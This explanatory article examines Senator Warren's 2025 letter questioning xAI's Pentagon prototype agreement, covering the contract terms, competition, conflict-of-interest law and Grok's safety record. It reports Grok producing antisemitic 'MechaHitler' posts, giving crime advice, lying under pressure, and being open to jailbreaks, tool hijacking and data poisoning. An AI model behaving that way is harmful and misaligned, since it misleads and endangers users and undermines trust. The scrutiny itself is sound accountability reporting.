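# Senator Warren's 2025 letter questioning xAI's Pentagon contract

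## What did the Pentagon award to xAI in July 2025?

On 10 September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth questioning an agreement worth up to $200 million between the Pentagon and xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. She objected to the record of xAI's chatbot Grok, Musk's recent role in government, and the company's possible use of government data. She gave Hegseth two weeks to answer.

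Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025). Republicans controlled the Senate, so she could not call a hearing or subpoena documents on her own, but she could write letters and publish them. Her office called the award "a $200 million contract" in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025), as did trade outlets such as MeriTalk. That description is slightly misleading, because $200 million was a ceiling and the legal instrument was looser than an ordinary contract.

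Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company's AI models and the chatbot built on them are both called Grok. The chatbot answers users publicly on the social network X, which xAI acquired in March 2025, according to the law firm Davis Polk in *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*. Until May 2025, Musk also helped lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort. He was a special government employee, a temporary federal official who may keep outside business interests but remains subject to conflict-of-interest law. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) discusses the new award alongside his work at DOGE and notes that xAI had last made news when its chatbot praised Hitler.

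### Four companies, one purpose

The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022 to merge several AI efforts and supply the armed services with expertise and infrastructure. On 14 July 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". OpenAI had received its agreement a month earlier, on 16 June, and a CDAO official said then that other companies would follow.

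The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows". An agent works through several steps towards a goal, using other software and checking back with a person only at certain points, whereas an ordinary chatbot just answers a question. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) compared such agents to virtual personal assistants that take over mundane tasks. As a hypothetical example, an agent might search maintenance records for a worn part, check the stock and draft the order for a supply officer to approve. The CDAO's chief, Doug Matty, also named wider uses in warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

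It is much harder to say what xAI would build. The other companies gave at least some details. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* quotes a blog post in which Google said it would supply its own AI chips and a product for building agents. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defence, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, but added that the applications were "yet to be determined".

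xAI used the day to launch a product line. FedScoop reported it under its launch name, "Grok for Government"; the company's own announcement now carries the title "xAI for Government". In that post xAI (2025) offered public bodies its newest model, Grok 4, along with custom models for national security work and engineers with security clearances. It also announced two separate pieces of business, which are easy to run together. One was the CDAO award. The other was a place on the General Services Administration (GSA) schedule, a catalogue from which any federal agency can buy at agreed prices. A catalogue listing commits no agency to buy anything, and xAI tied none of the products in its post to the Pentagon work in particular.

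The award also did not clear Grok to run on military networks. Before an agency uses an AI system, an official must formally accept its security risks by granting an authorisation to operate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, lists this step among the requirements in the White House's April 2025 guidance on buying AI. Each of the four companies needed authorisation for its own models, and they were at different stages. Anthropic had introduced models for defence customers in June, while xAI was still promising in July that its models would "soon" be available in classified settings.

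### Who is AIQ Phase LLC?

The Pentagon's daily contract announcements do not name xAI. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025) has three entries under the CDAO: Anthropic, Google Public Sector, and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. These three agreements and OpenAI's from June have consecutive numbers.

| Agreement number | Name in the Pentagon's list | Date listed | Company |
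|---|---|---|---|
| HQ0883-25-9-0012 | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | OpenAI |
| HQ0883-25-9-0013 | Google Public Sector LLC | 14 July 2025 | Google |
| HQ0883-25-9-0014 | Anthropic PBC | 14 July 2025 | Anthropic |
| HQ0883-25-9-0015 | AIQ Phase LLC | 14 July 2025 | xAI |

Elimination alone points to xAI, and the company's own paperwork confirms it. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, the June 2025 version of its terms for agencies buying through the GSA schedule, names the seller as "AIQ Phase LLC dba [doing business as] xAI", a Wyoming company with an address in Palo Alto. This document is separate from the Pentagon agreement, but it dates from the month before the award and carries the same legal name, so there is little doubt that the awardee is xAI.

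It is unclear why xAI sells to the government through this entity. Companies commonly use separate subsidiaries for government work. Google and OpenAI both used one, but theirs carry the parent's name. Private businesses that buy Grok deal with X.AI LLC, the company named in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026).

The Pentagon had posted entries for all four deals by 14 July, and DefenseScoop had covered OpenAI's award from the same daily list in June. Yet DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*, published the week of Warren's letter, wrongly stated that "no public contracting records have been posted online" about the deals. The unfamiliar name AIQ Phase may have misled the press. The statement is easier to defend if it meant the agreements themselves, with their statements of work. In the one-paragraph public entry for AIQ Phase, the Pentagon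 wrote that the company "will develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", and it used practically the same words for all four companies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

### Two million dollars, so far as the record goes

That paragraph does settle the money. It gives the agreement a value of $200,000,000 and then states that the Pentagon was obligating $1,999,998 at the time of award. A ceiling is the most an agreement can pay. An obligation is money the government has legally committed. The division is simple:

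$$\frac{1{,}999{,}998}{200{,}000{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

The other three companies got the same terms, so the four awards, which the press totaled at $800 million, began with about $8 million combined. "A $200 million contract" therefore overstates what the Pentagon had promised xAI by a factor of a hundred. The ceiling still matters to xAI and its rivals because it limits how much the work can grow under this agreement, but the Pentagon had no obligation to spend anywhere near that amount. Senator Warren's office (2026) later used more careful wording, describing the award in a March 2026 press release as "worth up to $200 million".

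Federal award data republished by the tracking service HigherGov show no sign that the award grew. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, the entry for AIQ Phase, lists both the obligated amount and the potential value as $2.0 million. The larger figure appears only in the Pentagon announcement copied below the entry. The entry was last modified in August 2025, so it does not reflect any later changes. It also gives an end date of 14 July 2027, a year later than the July 2026 completion date in the Pentagon's list.

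OpenAI's agreement shows how the programme was going at a later date. According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last modified on 31 March 2026, the Pentagon had extended that agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. Obligations were still $2.0 million after more than nine months. When OpenAI won the award, Breaking Defense had contrasted its one-year timetable with big Pentagon technology deals whose huge advertised value is spread over many years, with only a small part guaranteed. By March 2026, OpenAI's agreement seemed more like those deals. xAI's agreement may have gone differently, but there is no public evidence that it did, and neither HigherGov entry shows a follow-on production deal.

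The Pentagon took further steps with xAI in 2026. In February, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released a letter about Hegseth's announcement that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network, and in March Warren asked for a copy of an agreement covering classified systems. These decisions came half a year or more after the award, so they do not show what the CDAO signed in July 2025.

### How a prototype agreement works

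The Pentagon awarded xAI a "prototype other transaction agreement", called "other" because it is neither a standard procurement contract nor a grant. Congress set the rules for these agreements in the U.S. Code section *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*.

The buying office must start with a project that counts as a prototype. Congress defined the term to include a pilot, or a new defence use, of commercial technology, so a chatbot company adapting its product for military staff fits easily. The project must also pass one of four tests. The usual one is that a "nontraditional" contractor takes a significant part. This is roughly a firm that has not done Pentagon work under the government's full cost accounting standards in the past year. Firms of any size can qualify, and HigherGov lists AIQ Phase as a large business that did.

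If the Pentagon expects a project to cost between $100 million and $500 million, including options, the head of the contracting office must also state in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success, and may not delegate that decision. xAI's agreement falls in this range if it is measured by its ceiling. The CDAO said it used its own acquisition authority for the awards, so the decision would have been made by someone close to the office that wanted the technology.

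The two sides then negotiate. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has standard clauses on pricing, cost records, intellectual property and much else. Other transactions are exempt from it. Officials and the company start from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper", so the agreement includes a protection for the government only if an official thinks to add it. These agreements are faster and give the government access to companies that would refuse to build a special accounting system for one customer. GAO has repeatedly found that they also risk weakening accountability and leaving the government with less information about what the contractor's work costs.

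Congress still applies the procurement ethics statutes to these agreements, as it does to ordinary purchases. It also requires a clause giving GAO access to a company's records when an agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments. The clause does not bind a company that has signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, which can exempt newcomers. Whether this exemption covers xAI is not public.

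The type of agreement is poor evidence that Musk got special treatment. All four companies got the same kind, and in March 2025 Hegseth had told the Pentagon to use other transactions by default for software programmes. GAO counted more than $16 billion in obligations through other transactions for prototypes in fiscal year 2024.

If a company completes its prototype successfully, the Pentagon may give it a production deal without inviting other bids, either as another flexible agreement or as a standard contract. A defence procurement rule, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, exempts such standard contracts from the normal competition requirements. OpenAI said its project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". A follow-on deal above $100 million requires a senior official's written finding that it is essential to critical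 national security objectives, and notice to the congressional defence committees. It also requires that the Pentagon used competitive procedures to choose the company for the prototype.

### What "competed" means here

HigherGov's entry for AIQ Phase lists the extent of competition as "competed" and the method as "program solicitation", meaning a published call for proposals. It lists the number of bidders as "not applicable" and does not link to a particular call. OpenAI's entry has the same codes.

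One public call fits the description. CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area* invited companies to submit five-minute video pitches from 1 May 2025 through Tradewinds, the office's online marketplace for AI products. The office planned to spend about $50 million that fiscal year across several contracts, and said it might prefer companies whose systems already ran on government networks or held an equivalent authorisation. The $8 million initially obligated would fit within that budget, but the combined contract ceilings would not. The link between this call and the awards is a guess, and Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace's *Awarded Solutions*, which omits classified awards, lists none of the four companies.

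If the awards did come through Tradewinds, they could count as "competed" even if nobody compared Grok with a rival model. Under CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025), the version in force from that September, a panel assesses each pitch on its merits. Once officials judge a pitch "awardable", it legally counts as having been through competition, and any Pentagon office may negotiate a deal "without further competition". Results normally arrive within a month of each monthly deadline, so a company that pitched in May could have held an award by mid-July.

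The code shows that officials recorded a competitive procedure, which is enough to keep a production deal possible. It doesn't show how many companies applied, who assessed xAI or when xAI came under consideration. A former Pentagon contracting official, whom Warren cited, said the xAI deal "came out of nowhere", and the code is consistent with that account.

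## What did the letter ask, and was it right about Grok's safety?

Warren's letter gave Hegseth until 24 September 2025 to answer. According to DefenseScoop, she asked him dozens of questions, which her office condensed to five in its press release. The five were whether officials had ever discussed the contract with Musk while he was a special government employee, whether it had gone through a "DOGE review", what xAI's scope of work was, how the Pentagon planned to use Grok in its operations, and who would be accountable for any operational or security failures that Grok caused. The Verge also saw the letter, and Field reported in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* that Warren wanted to know how xAI's agreement differed from the other three.

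Hegseth had no legal duty to reply, because Warren could not back her questions with a subpoena. But the letter put them on the public record, and she could raise them again when Pentagon officials came before the Armed Services Committee.

Warren wrote only about xAI, and her press secretary told DefenseScoop that she had sent nothing about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the letter she called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling". All chatbots make mistakes, and users can talk most of them into saying something awful, so on safety her claim holds only if Grok was worse than its rivals.

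### False answers

Warren's office said Grok had given wrong names, dates and details when users asked about historical events and natural disasters, but conceded that all generative AI has this problem. MeriTalk reported that Warren also pointed to failures on basic tests.

Grok did very badly in a 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Grok 3 got 94% of its queries wrong, against 67% for ChatGPT Search and 37% for Perplexity, the best of the eight, according to Government Technology. But the task was narrow, and Grok 3 was a generation older than the Grok 4 that xAI was offering to government.

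Other tests make inaccuracy look like an industry-wide problem. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), published six days before the letter, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. For three chatbots whose makers the Pentagon had also hired, Euronews (2025) gave rates of 40% (ChatGPT), 17% (Google's Gemini) and 10% (Anthropic's Claude).

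Warren treated Grok as different because of Musk's approach to training it. In June 2025 he asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. In the PolitiFact fact-check *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) found many falsehoods among the responses, including a claim that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Warren was right about the request and the responses, but Czopek did not establish whether xAI later trained Grok on any of those responses.

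### "White genocide" and "MechaHitler"

In May 2025, Grok began answering X users' questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Czopek quotes one reply to a question about a pitcher's pay. In it, Grok didn't mention baseball but called the genocide claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had rejected it. The same month, Grok said it was "skeptical" that Nazi Germany had killed six million Jews, which was Holocaust denial. Warren's charge covered both episodes and was accurate.

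xAI blamed the "white genocide" replies on an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that steer a chatbot's answers. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the reviews and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It had already had a similar embarrassment in February, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed that one on a new colleague.

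The worst episode came in July. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", posted stereotypes about Jewish surnames and named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate".

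Warren's office said that Grok had recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts. She quoted NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which reports that those accounts goaded Grok into it, but her press release left that detail out. However, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

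xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday and paused Grok's replies. Its apology, late that Friday, gave a different cause. The company said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally revived a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran experiments on the wording and settled on three lines as the culprits. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to match the tone of the post and to reply like a human. In a thread full of extremists, Grok therefore wrote like an extremist. xAI said it had deleted the old code, rebuilt the system around it and would publish the new prompt.

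The timing fits the explanation, since 16 hours from 11 pm on 7 July ends at 3 pm on 8 July, and NPR saw Grok's text replies stop that afternoon. The rest of the explanation depends on xAI's own investigation. Whichever instructions caused the posts, xAI had written them, and a few sentences were enough. The Pentagon announced its award six days after the posts.

### Advice on murder and terrorism

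Warren quoted a report that Grok "will happily give you advice on how to commit murders and terrorist attacks". The quotation comes from Kelsey Piper's Vox article of 28 February 2025, for which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) gave a full citation in a later letter.

xAI has more or less admitted this one. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and could be hijacked by instructions planted in the material they read. The charge was therefore sound for the Grok of early 2025. Warren made it in the present tense in September, by which time xAI was selling a newer model and said it had fixed most of the problem.

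### Did Grok lack the usual safeguards?

In July, it was fair to criticize xAI's safety reporting. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model had come out with no system card (also called a model card), the safety report that AI companies customarily publish with a major release. xAI had only a draft risk framework from February, which promised an updated version within three months (xAI, 2025), but the update took six months.

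The Grok 4 model card and the finished risk framework are both dated 20 August 2025, three weeks before the letter of 10 September. Field's statement that xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4 was therefore out of date by then. So was DefenseScoop's statement, which followed The Verge, that xAI had not alluded to protections against chemical and biological misuse. Field's article places the July posts "last month", so parts of it were probably written in August.

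Warren's office made a slightly different claim, that Grok "does not appear to apply customary safety filters". In the model card xAI described filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, along with a policy of refusing clearly criminal requests. It also published test results:

| What xAI measured | Grok 4's result |
|---|---|
| Answers given to clearly criminal requests | 0% |
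| The same, with a "jailbreak" (wording meant to defeat the safeguards) | 0–1% |
| Harmful tasks accepted when working as an agent | 14% |
| Successful attempts to hijack the model through its tools | 2% |
| Lying under pressure | 43% |

The top two rows come from xAI's own set of questions, and there is reason to doubt how much they prove. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, reports that the model, tested after xAI had published the card, still answered a plain request about making a chemical weapon. About a week later it refused. The safeguards xAI described in August thus seem to have started working properly only around the beginning of September, days before Warren wrote. The critique also faults xAI for not reporting any red teaming of its safeguards, meaning deliberate attempts by testers to break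 them.

The 43% comes from MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that compares a model's answers when it has a reason to lie with its answers when asked neutrally. In its risk framework, xAI (2025) said it would release a model only if it lied on fewer than half of the questions. Grok 4 met this limit. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that a week after setting this limit, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI reasoned that few people would use a coding agent as a general assistant. That may be true, but the framework has no such exception, and the limit is a weak safeguard if xAI can waive it within a week.

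xAI also claimed in the framework that its security could keep a motivated criminal group, or any other attacker short of a state, from stealing its critical model information. That same week the BBC reported that hundreds of thousands of Grok users' conversations had turned up in Google's search results. Leaked chats are not stolen models, but a defence customer would worry about both.

So Warren was wrong if she meant that Grok had no filters in September 2025. She may have meant that xAI had added them late and tested them lightly, which is better supported.

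### The chatbot on X and the model the Pentagon would run

The natural reply is that every leading model makes mistakes, and that a government would not use the same Grok that runs on X. A military version would have different instructions and no reason to copy the tone of strangers' posts. xAI made the main point itself in July, when it said the cause of the antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The posts also came from Grok 3, by Czopek's account, and Musk replaced that model with Grok 4 the next day.

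This answers the "white genocide" replies and much of the "MechaHitler" affair well, but it answers the advice on murder less well, since xAI attributed that failing to the models. It also doesn't explain why such a small change had such a large effect. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the developer Ian Bicking, who argued that a tweak to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, Grok was already easier to push than those models, and the instructions merely exposed this.

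Microsoft sells Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service and ran its own safety tests on the model, without using threads from X. In its catalogue entry, *Grok 4*, Microsoft describes the model as "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated and offered through the same channel, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft had a commercial reason to describe the model more favorably. Its findings support the description "uniquely troubling" better than anything Grok posted on X, although the comparison may not have included all three of xAI's rivals at the Pentagon.

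A government version of Grok could have weaker safeguards than the public one. xAI wrote in the model card that putting its refusal policy into the system prompt "greatly reduces" harmful answers. An agency that replaced that prompt with its own would remove the X bot's personality, but perhaps also some of the protection.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that the July posts showed how companies can nudge their models towards a particular view, which "gives them far too much control over our military systems". Any vendor could do this, but xAI had blamed changes to Grok's instructions for three public failures in six months. Khlaaf also thought that none of the four companies' models would be likely to meet the usual defence standards for critical military work. On that view, all four Pentagon contracts were troubling, which counts against Warren's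 decision to write only about xAI's.

### What came out in 2026

In January 2026, sexualised pictures of real people made with Grok's image tools flooded X. Warren cited press reports of researchers' estimates that Grok had made more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. Several state attorneys general and US allies opened investigations. Musk, who says he is committed to preventing child exploitation, announced that xAI would restrict the tools to paying customers.

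An image generator on a social network is very different from software that summarises maintenance records, so the episode is little evidence of how Grok would perform for the Pentagon. It is some evidence about xAI, though, because the company by then had a refusal policy that named child sexual exploitation. *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, described "system-level failures" and repeated a request, first made in August 2025, that the White House budget office suspend federal use of Grok. Agencies could at that point get Grok for 42 cents per organisation under the GSA's deal with xAI.

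xAI did go on adding to its safety documents. In December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a new framework to comply with a California law on frontier AI. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, for a later model, it cautioned that Grok was not intended for autonomous high-stakes decisions in safety-critical systems without human oversight.

The most serious evidence appeared on 27 February 2026 in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*. A GSA team had written a report on Grok's safety problems and circulated it to senior officials. The Journal quoted the report's finding of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", which fits what xAI had written about its reliance on the system prompt. People familiar with the matter said safety concerns were the main reason Grok was still missing from USAi, the GSA's site where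 federal employees try out AI models. The GSA told the newspaper that it had followed its established procedures.

In November 2024, ten months before Warren's letter, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of US electronic intelligence, conducted a classified review of several models. The Journal's sources said that the review found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude, and that this discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using it. But the review predates Grok 4 by eight months, and nobody outside government can check what the concerns were or whether xAI has since dealt with them.

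People who had reviewed Grok for government use told the Journal that more recent tests showed it was unusually vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data behind a model to distort its answers. Officials had also found that Grok was good at playing the enemy in war games.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had left about two weeks before the article appeared. His team had earlier sent memos to superiors questioning whether Grok was safe and met government ethics standards. According to the Journal's sources, he resigned partly because he felt that safety had become an afterthought in the Pentagon's push for AI. Johnson has not said so publicly. When the newspaper asked, he pointed to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his team and wrote that they had "continually faced" impossible situations.

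His departure and the GSA's statement are on the record. The contents of the NSA review, the GSA report and the Pentagon memos are known only through the Journal's reporting, which came mostly from unnamed sources. Warren relied on the same article when she wrote to Hegseth again in March, so her letter is not independent confirmation of those contents.

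## Did Musk's government role give xAI an improper advantage?

There is no public evidence that Musk used his government job to win xAI its Pentagon award. But the timing made it possible, and xAI's late entry into the programme gave Warren good reason to ask whether he had.

Warren raised three possibilities in the letter. Officials might have given Musk "inappropriate or undue consideration" for the award. His companies might be profiting from data he could see at DOGE. And xAI might get so much freedom to use government data that the Pentagon would struggle to change suppliers.

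### A late addition

The suspicion of favouritism rests largely on a 22 July 2025 NBC News report by David Ingram and Ben Goggin. They interviewed Glenn Parham, a former AI technical lead at the CDAO, who said that planning for the awards began in October 2024, before Trump took office, and that no one had spoken to xAI by the time he left in March 2025. Warren accordingly cited reports, as Field noted, that xAI was a "late-in-the-game addition under the Trump administration". The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk’s xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access* retells Parham's account.

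The former contracting official whom Senator Warren's office quoted also said other companies had been under consideration for months. Parham's job was technical, so the official may be a second witness, or "contracting official" may be a loose description of Parham.

| Date | Event | Musk's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Planning for the awards begins, according to Parham | Outside government |
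| March 2025 | Parham leaves the CDAO; Musk visits the Pentagon | Special government employee |
| 21 May 2025 | Hegseth meets Musk and the xAI team | Special government employee |
| Late May 2025 | Musk leaves government | Leaving office |
| June 2025 | OpenAI gets its award; Trump and Musk fall out | Outside government |
| 14 July 2025 | The CDAO announces xAI's award | Outside government |

If Parham is right, xAI went from no contact to a signed agreement in about four months, and Musk was in government for more than half of that time. The two sides also needed time to negotiate, so the Pentagon probably chose xAI some time before 14 July. That makes it more likely that it chose xAI while Musk was in office, but it could still have done so in June. Parham had already left and cannot say who proposed xAI, or when.

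The meeting on 21 May is the most direct link between Musk and the Pentagon as a buyer. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, confirmed that Hegseth had met "Elon Musk and other members of the X AI team", according to Reuters' *US Defense Secretary Hegseth meets Musk for second time at Pentagon*. He described the meeting as part of the department's contact with "AI industry CEOs". Musk was therefore there as the head of a possible supplier while he was also a White House adviser. Parnell did not say whether they discussed a contract award, which is roughly what Warren asked in September.

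The late start has an innocent explanation. xAI was little more than a year old when planning began, and it released a stronger model, Grok 3, in February 2025. Officials therefore had less reason to include it on a list in October 2024 than in May 2025.

### What would break the law?

*Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 208* of the U.S. Code, the main conflict-of-interest law, makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a government matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. Such matters include contracts, and taking part includes giving advice or a recommendation as well as making the decision. The law explicitly covers special government employees, so Musk's temporary status did not exempt him.

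To prove a violation, prosecutors would have to show that Musk took part in xAI's award, or in the programme behind it, in his official role before he left government. His financial interest would be easy to establish, since he founded and ran the company, but his participation would be harder to prove. The dates in the table and the fact that he benefited are not enough, though an email from him recommending xAI to the CDAO might be.

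Whether § 208 covers what Musk said to Hegseth depends on the role he was acting in. The statute would not cover a sales pitch for Grok made purely on xAI's behalf, but it probably would cover advice he gave as a White House official on which AI the Pentagon should buy. He could easily have done both in one conversation, and without notes of the meeting, outsiders cannot tell whether he did.

Musk could have obtained a waiver in advance, but only if the official responsible for his appointment found in writing that his interest was too small to be likely to affect his service to the government. It is hard to see how an official could make that finding about xAI's founder and an xAI award. Members of the public can request copies of such waivers, so a request could settle whether he received one.

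According to Reuters, the White House had promised that Musk would recuse himself if his business interests conflicted with his work on cutting spending. xAI was seeking new money, however, so the promise as reported may not have applied to its contract. A recusal that covered AI purchases would largely answer Warren's concern.

A simpler rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation bars contracting officers from knowingly awarding a contract to a business that a government employee owns or controls, with some leniency for special government employees. It does not apply to this award, because the regulation does not cover other transaction agreements and Musk was no longer a government employee on 14 July.

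The procurement ethics statutes, which the U.S. Code extends to prototype agreements, prohibit anyone from knowingly obtaining a competitor's bid information, or the government's own notes on choosing a supplier, before the award. If someone at DOGE had shown xAI what Google or OpenAI was proposing, that could be a violation even if Musk had no say in choosing xAI. There is no public evidence that this happened.

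"Undue consideration" covers much more than these offences. If an official had favoured xAI to please Musk, and Musk had taken no part, the official would have treated the other companies unfairly, but Musk would not have broken § 208. Warren's staff had recognised this difference in June 2025 in *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), a list of actions that benefited Musk's companies. They wrote that agencies were "perhaps influenced by Musk or seeking his favor", and conceded that not every item was illegal.

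### What was a "DOGE review"?

Warren also asked whether the award had gone through a "DOGE review". In February 2025, Trump ordered agency heads to work with DOGE staff placed in each agency to review contracts and cancel or change the ones they judged wasteful. The order exempted spending related to the military, but DOGE still worked at the Pentagon. In its June list, Warren's office said DOGE was seeking changes to Pentagon contracts and called this a clear conflict of interest because Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had billions of dollars' worth of them.

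It is not known whether DOGE reviewed the xAI award. If it did, people Musk had recently led would have been deciding whether to approve a deal with his company, and they might have been reluctant to reject it even after he left. But § 208 covers an employee's own financial interests and those of certain people and organisations close to him, such as his spouse or an outside employer, and loyalty to a former boss is not a financial interest.

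The law also applies to Pentagon officials who owned part of xAI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who manages the department's dealings with AI companies, made $24 million by selling a stake in xAI that was worth about $1 million when he took office, according to International Business Times UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. The Pentagon says he followed the rules. The CDAO came under his authority only in August 2025, a month after the award, so his stake is more relevant to the department's later decisions about Grok than to the award itself.

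### The case against favouritism

xAI got the same ceiling and the same opening sum as its three rivals. If somebody was doing Musk a favour, it did not extend to better terms. But equal terms cannot explain why xAI was in the group to begin with, and for a company with little record of government work, an equal share may have been favour enough. NBC reported that xAI lacked the kind of reputation or track record that usually leads to lucrative government contracts.

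The feud between Trump and Musk that summer is a better argument for the Pentagon. Mathews reported that Trump threatened in June to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that the two men were still at odds in the weeks before the award. An official hoping to please the president in July would have been unlikely to choose Musk's company. The feud is weaker evidence about April and May, when Musk was still in the White House. He also kept some connections there. Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had gone to work for xAI and was promoting its government products on the day of the award.

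The Pentagon also had an ordinary business reason to sign several companies. Morgan Plummer argued for engaging many suppliers in the NBC report, and the Pentagon told Mathews that it wanted "to broaden DoD use of and experience in frontier AI capabilities". A buyer that tries four models can compare them on its own work and switch if one fails or becomes too expensive. This is a good reason to have more than one supplier, and by July xAI was a plausible candidate, but the explanation would be more convincing with some record of how officials compared the candidates.

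### DOGE, Grok and government data

Warren's second concern was that Musk and his companies "may be improperly benefitting" from his "unparalleled access" to Pentagon data while in office, as she wrote in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon’s Use of Musk’s Grok AI*. It is unclear how much of that data he saw himself. Before he visited the Pentagon in March, a media report said he would be briefed on secret war plans for China, but he and Trump denied it.

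On 23 May 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* cited three unnamed people who said that Musk's DOGE team was increasingly using Grok to analyse government data. One of them said the team had a customised version, according to InnovationAus' copy of the report, *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*.

Deccan Herald's copy of the Reuters story, *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in US government, raising conflict concerns* (2025), cites experts who said Musk could benefit if xAI used the government data to train Grok, or if he saw private contracting information from agencies that his companies do business with. Richard Painter, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said his assessment of the possible conflict of interest depended on whether Musk had been directly involved in the decisions to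 use Grok, according to the law school's *Prof. Richard Painter Quoted by Reuters About Musk’s Possible Conflict of Interest* (2025).

Reuters also reported that DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok before the department approved it. A department spokesperson denied this, saying that DOGE "hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). That month, the department cut off its employees' access to all commercial AI tools, after suspecting that some employees had used them improperly with sensitive data.

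House members complained about an earlier case in a letter released by Representative Don Beyer's office, *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI*. A DOGE staffer who also worked for SpaceX had reportedly built an assistant for his colleagues using Grok-2, an older xAI model, and hosted it on his own website. Anything his colleagues typed into it would have left government systems and could have reached xAI, depending on how he had connected the model.

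If these reports are accurate, DOGE was careless about keeping government work separate from Musk's products. The reports do not establish that Pentagon data reached xAI, or that xAI trained a model on any government data. Inside information on prices also seems unlikely to have helped xAI win this award, because the Pentagon gave all four companies the same sum. It would be more useful later, when the companies compete for larger deals.

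### Could the Pentagon get stuck with Grok?

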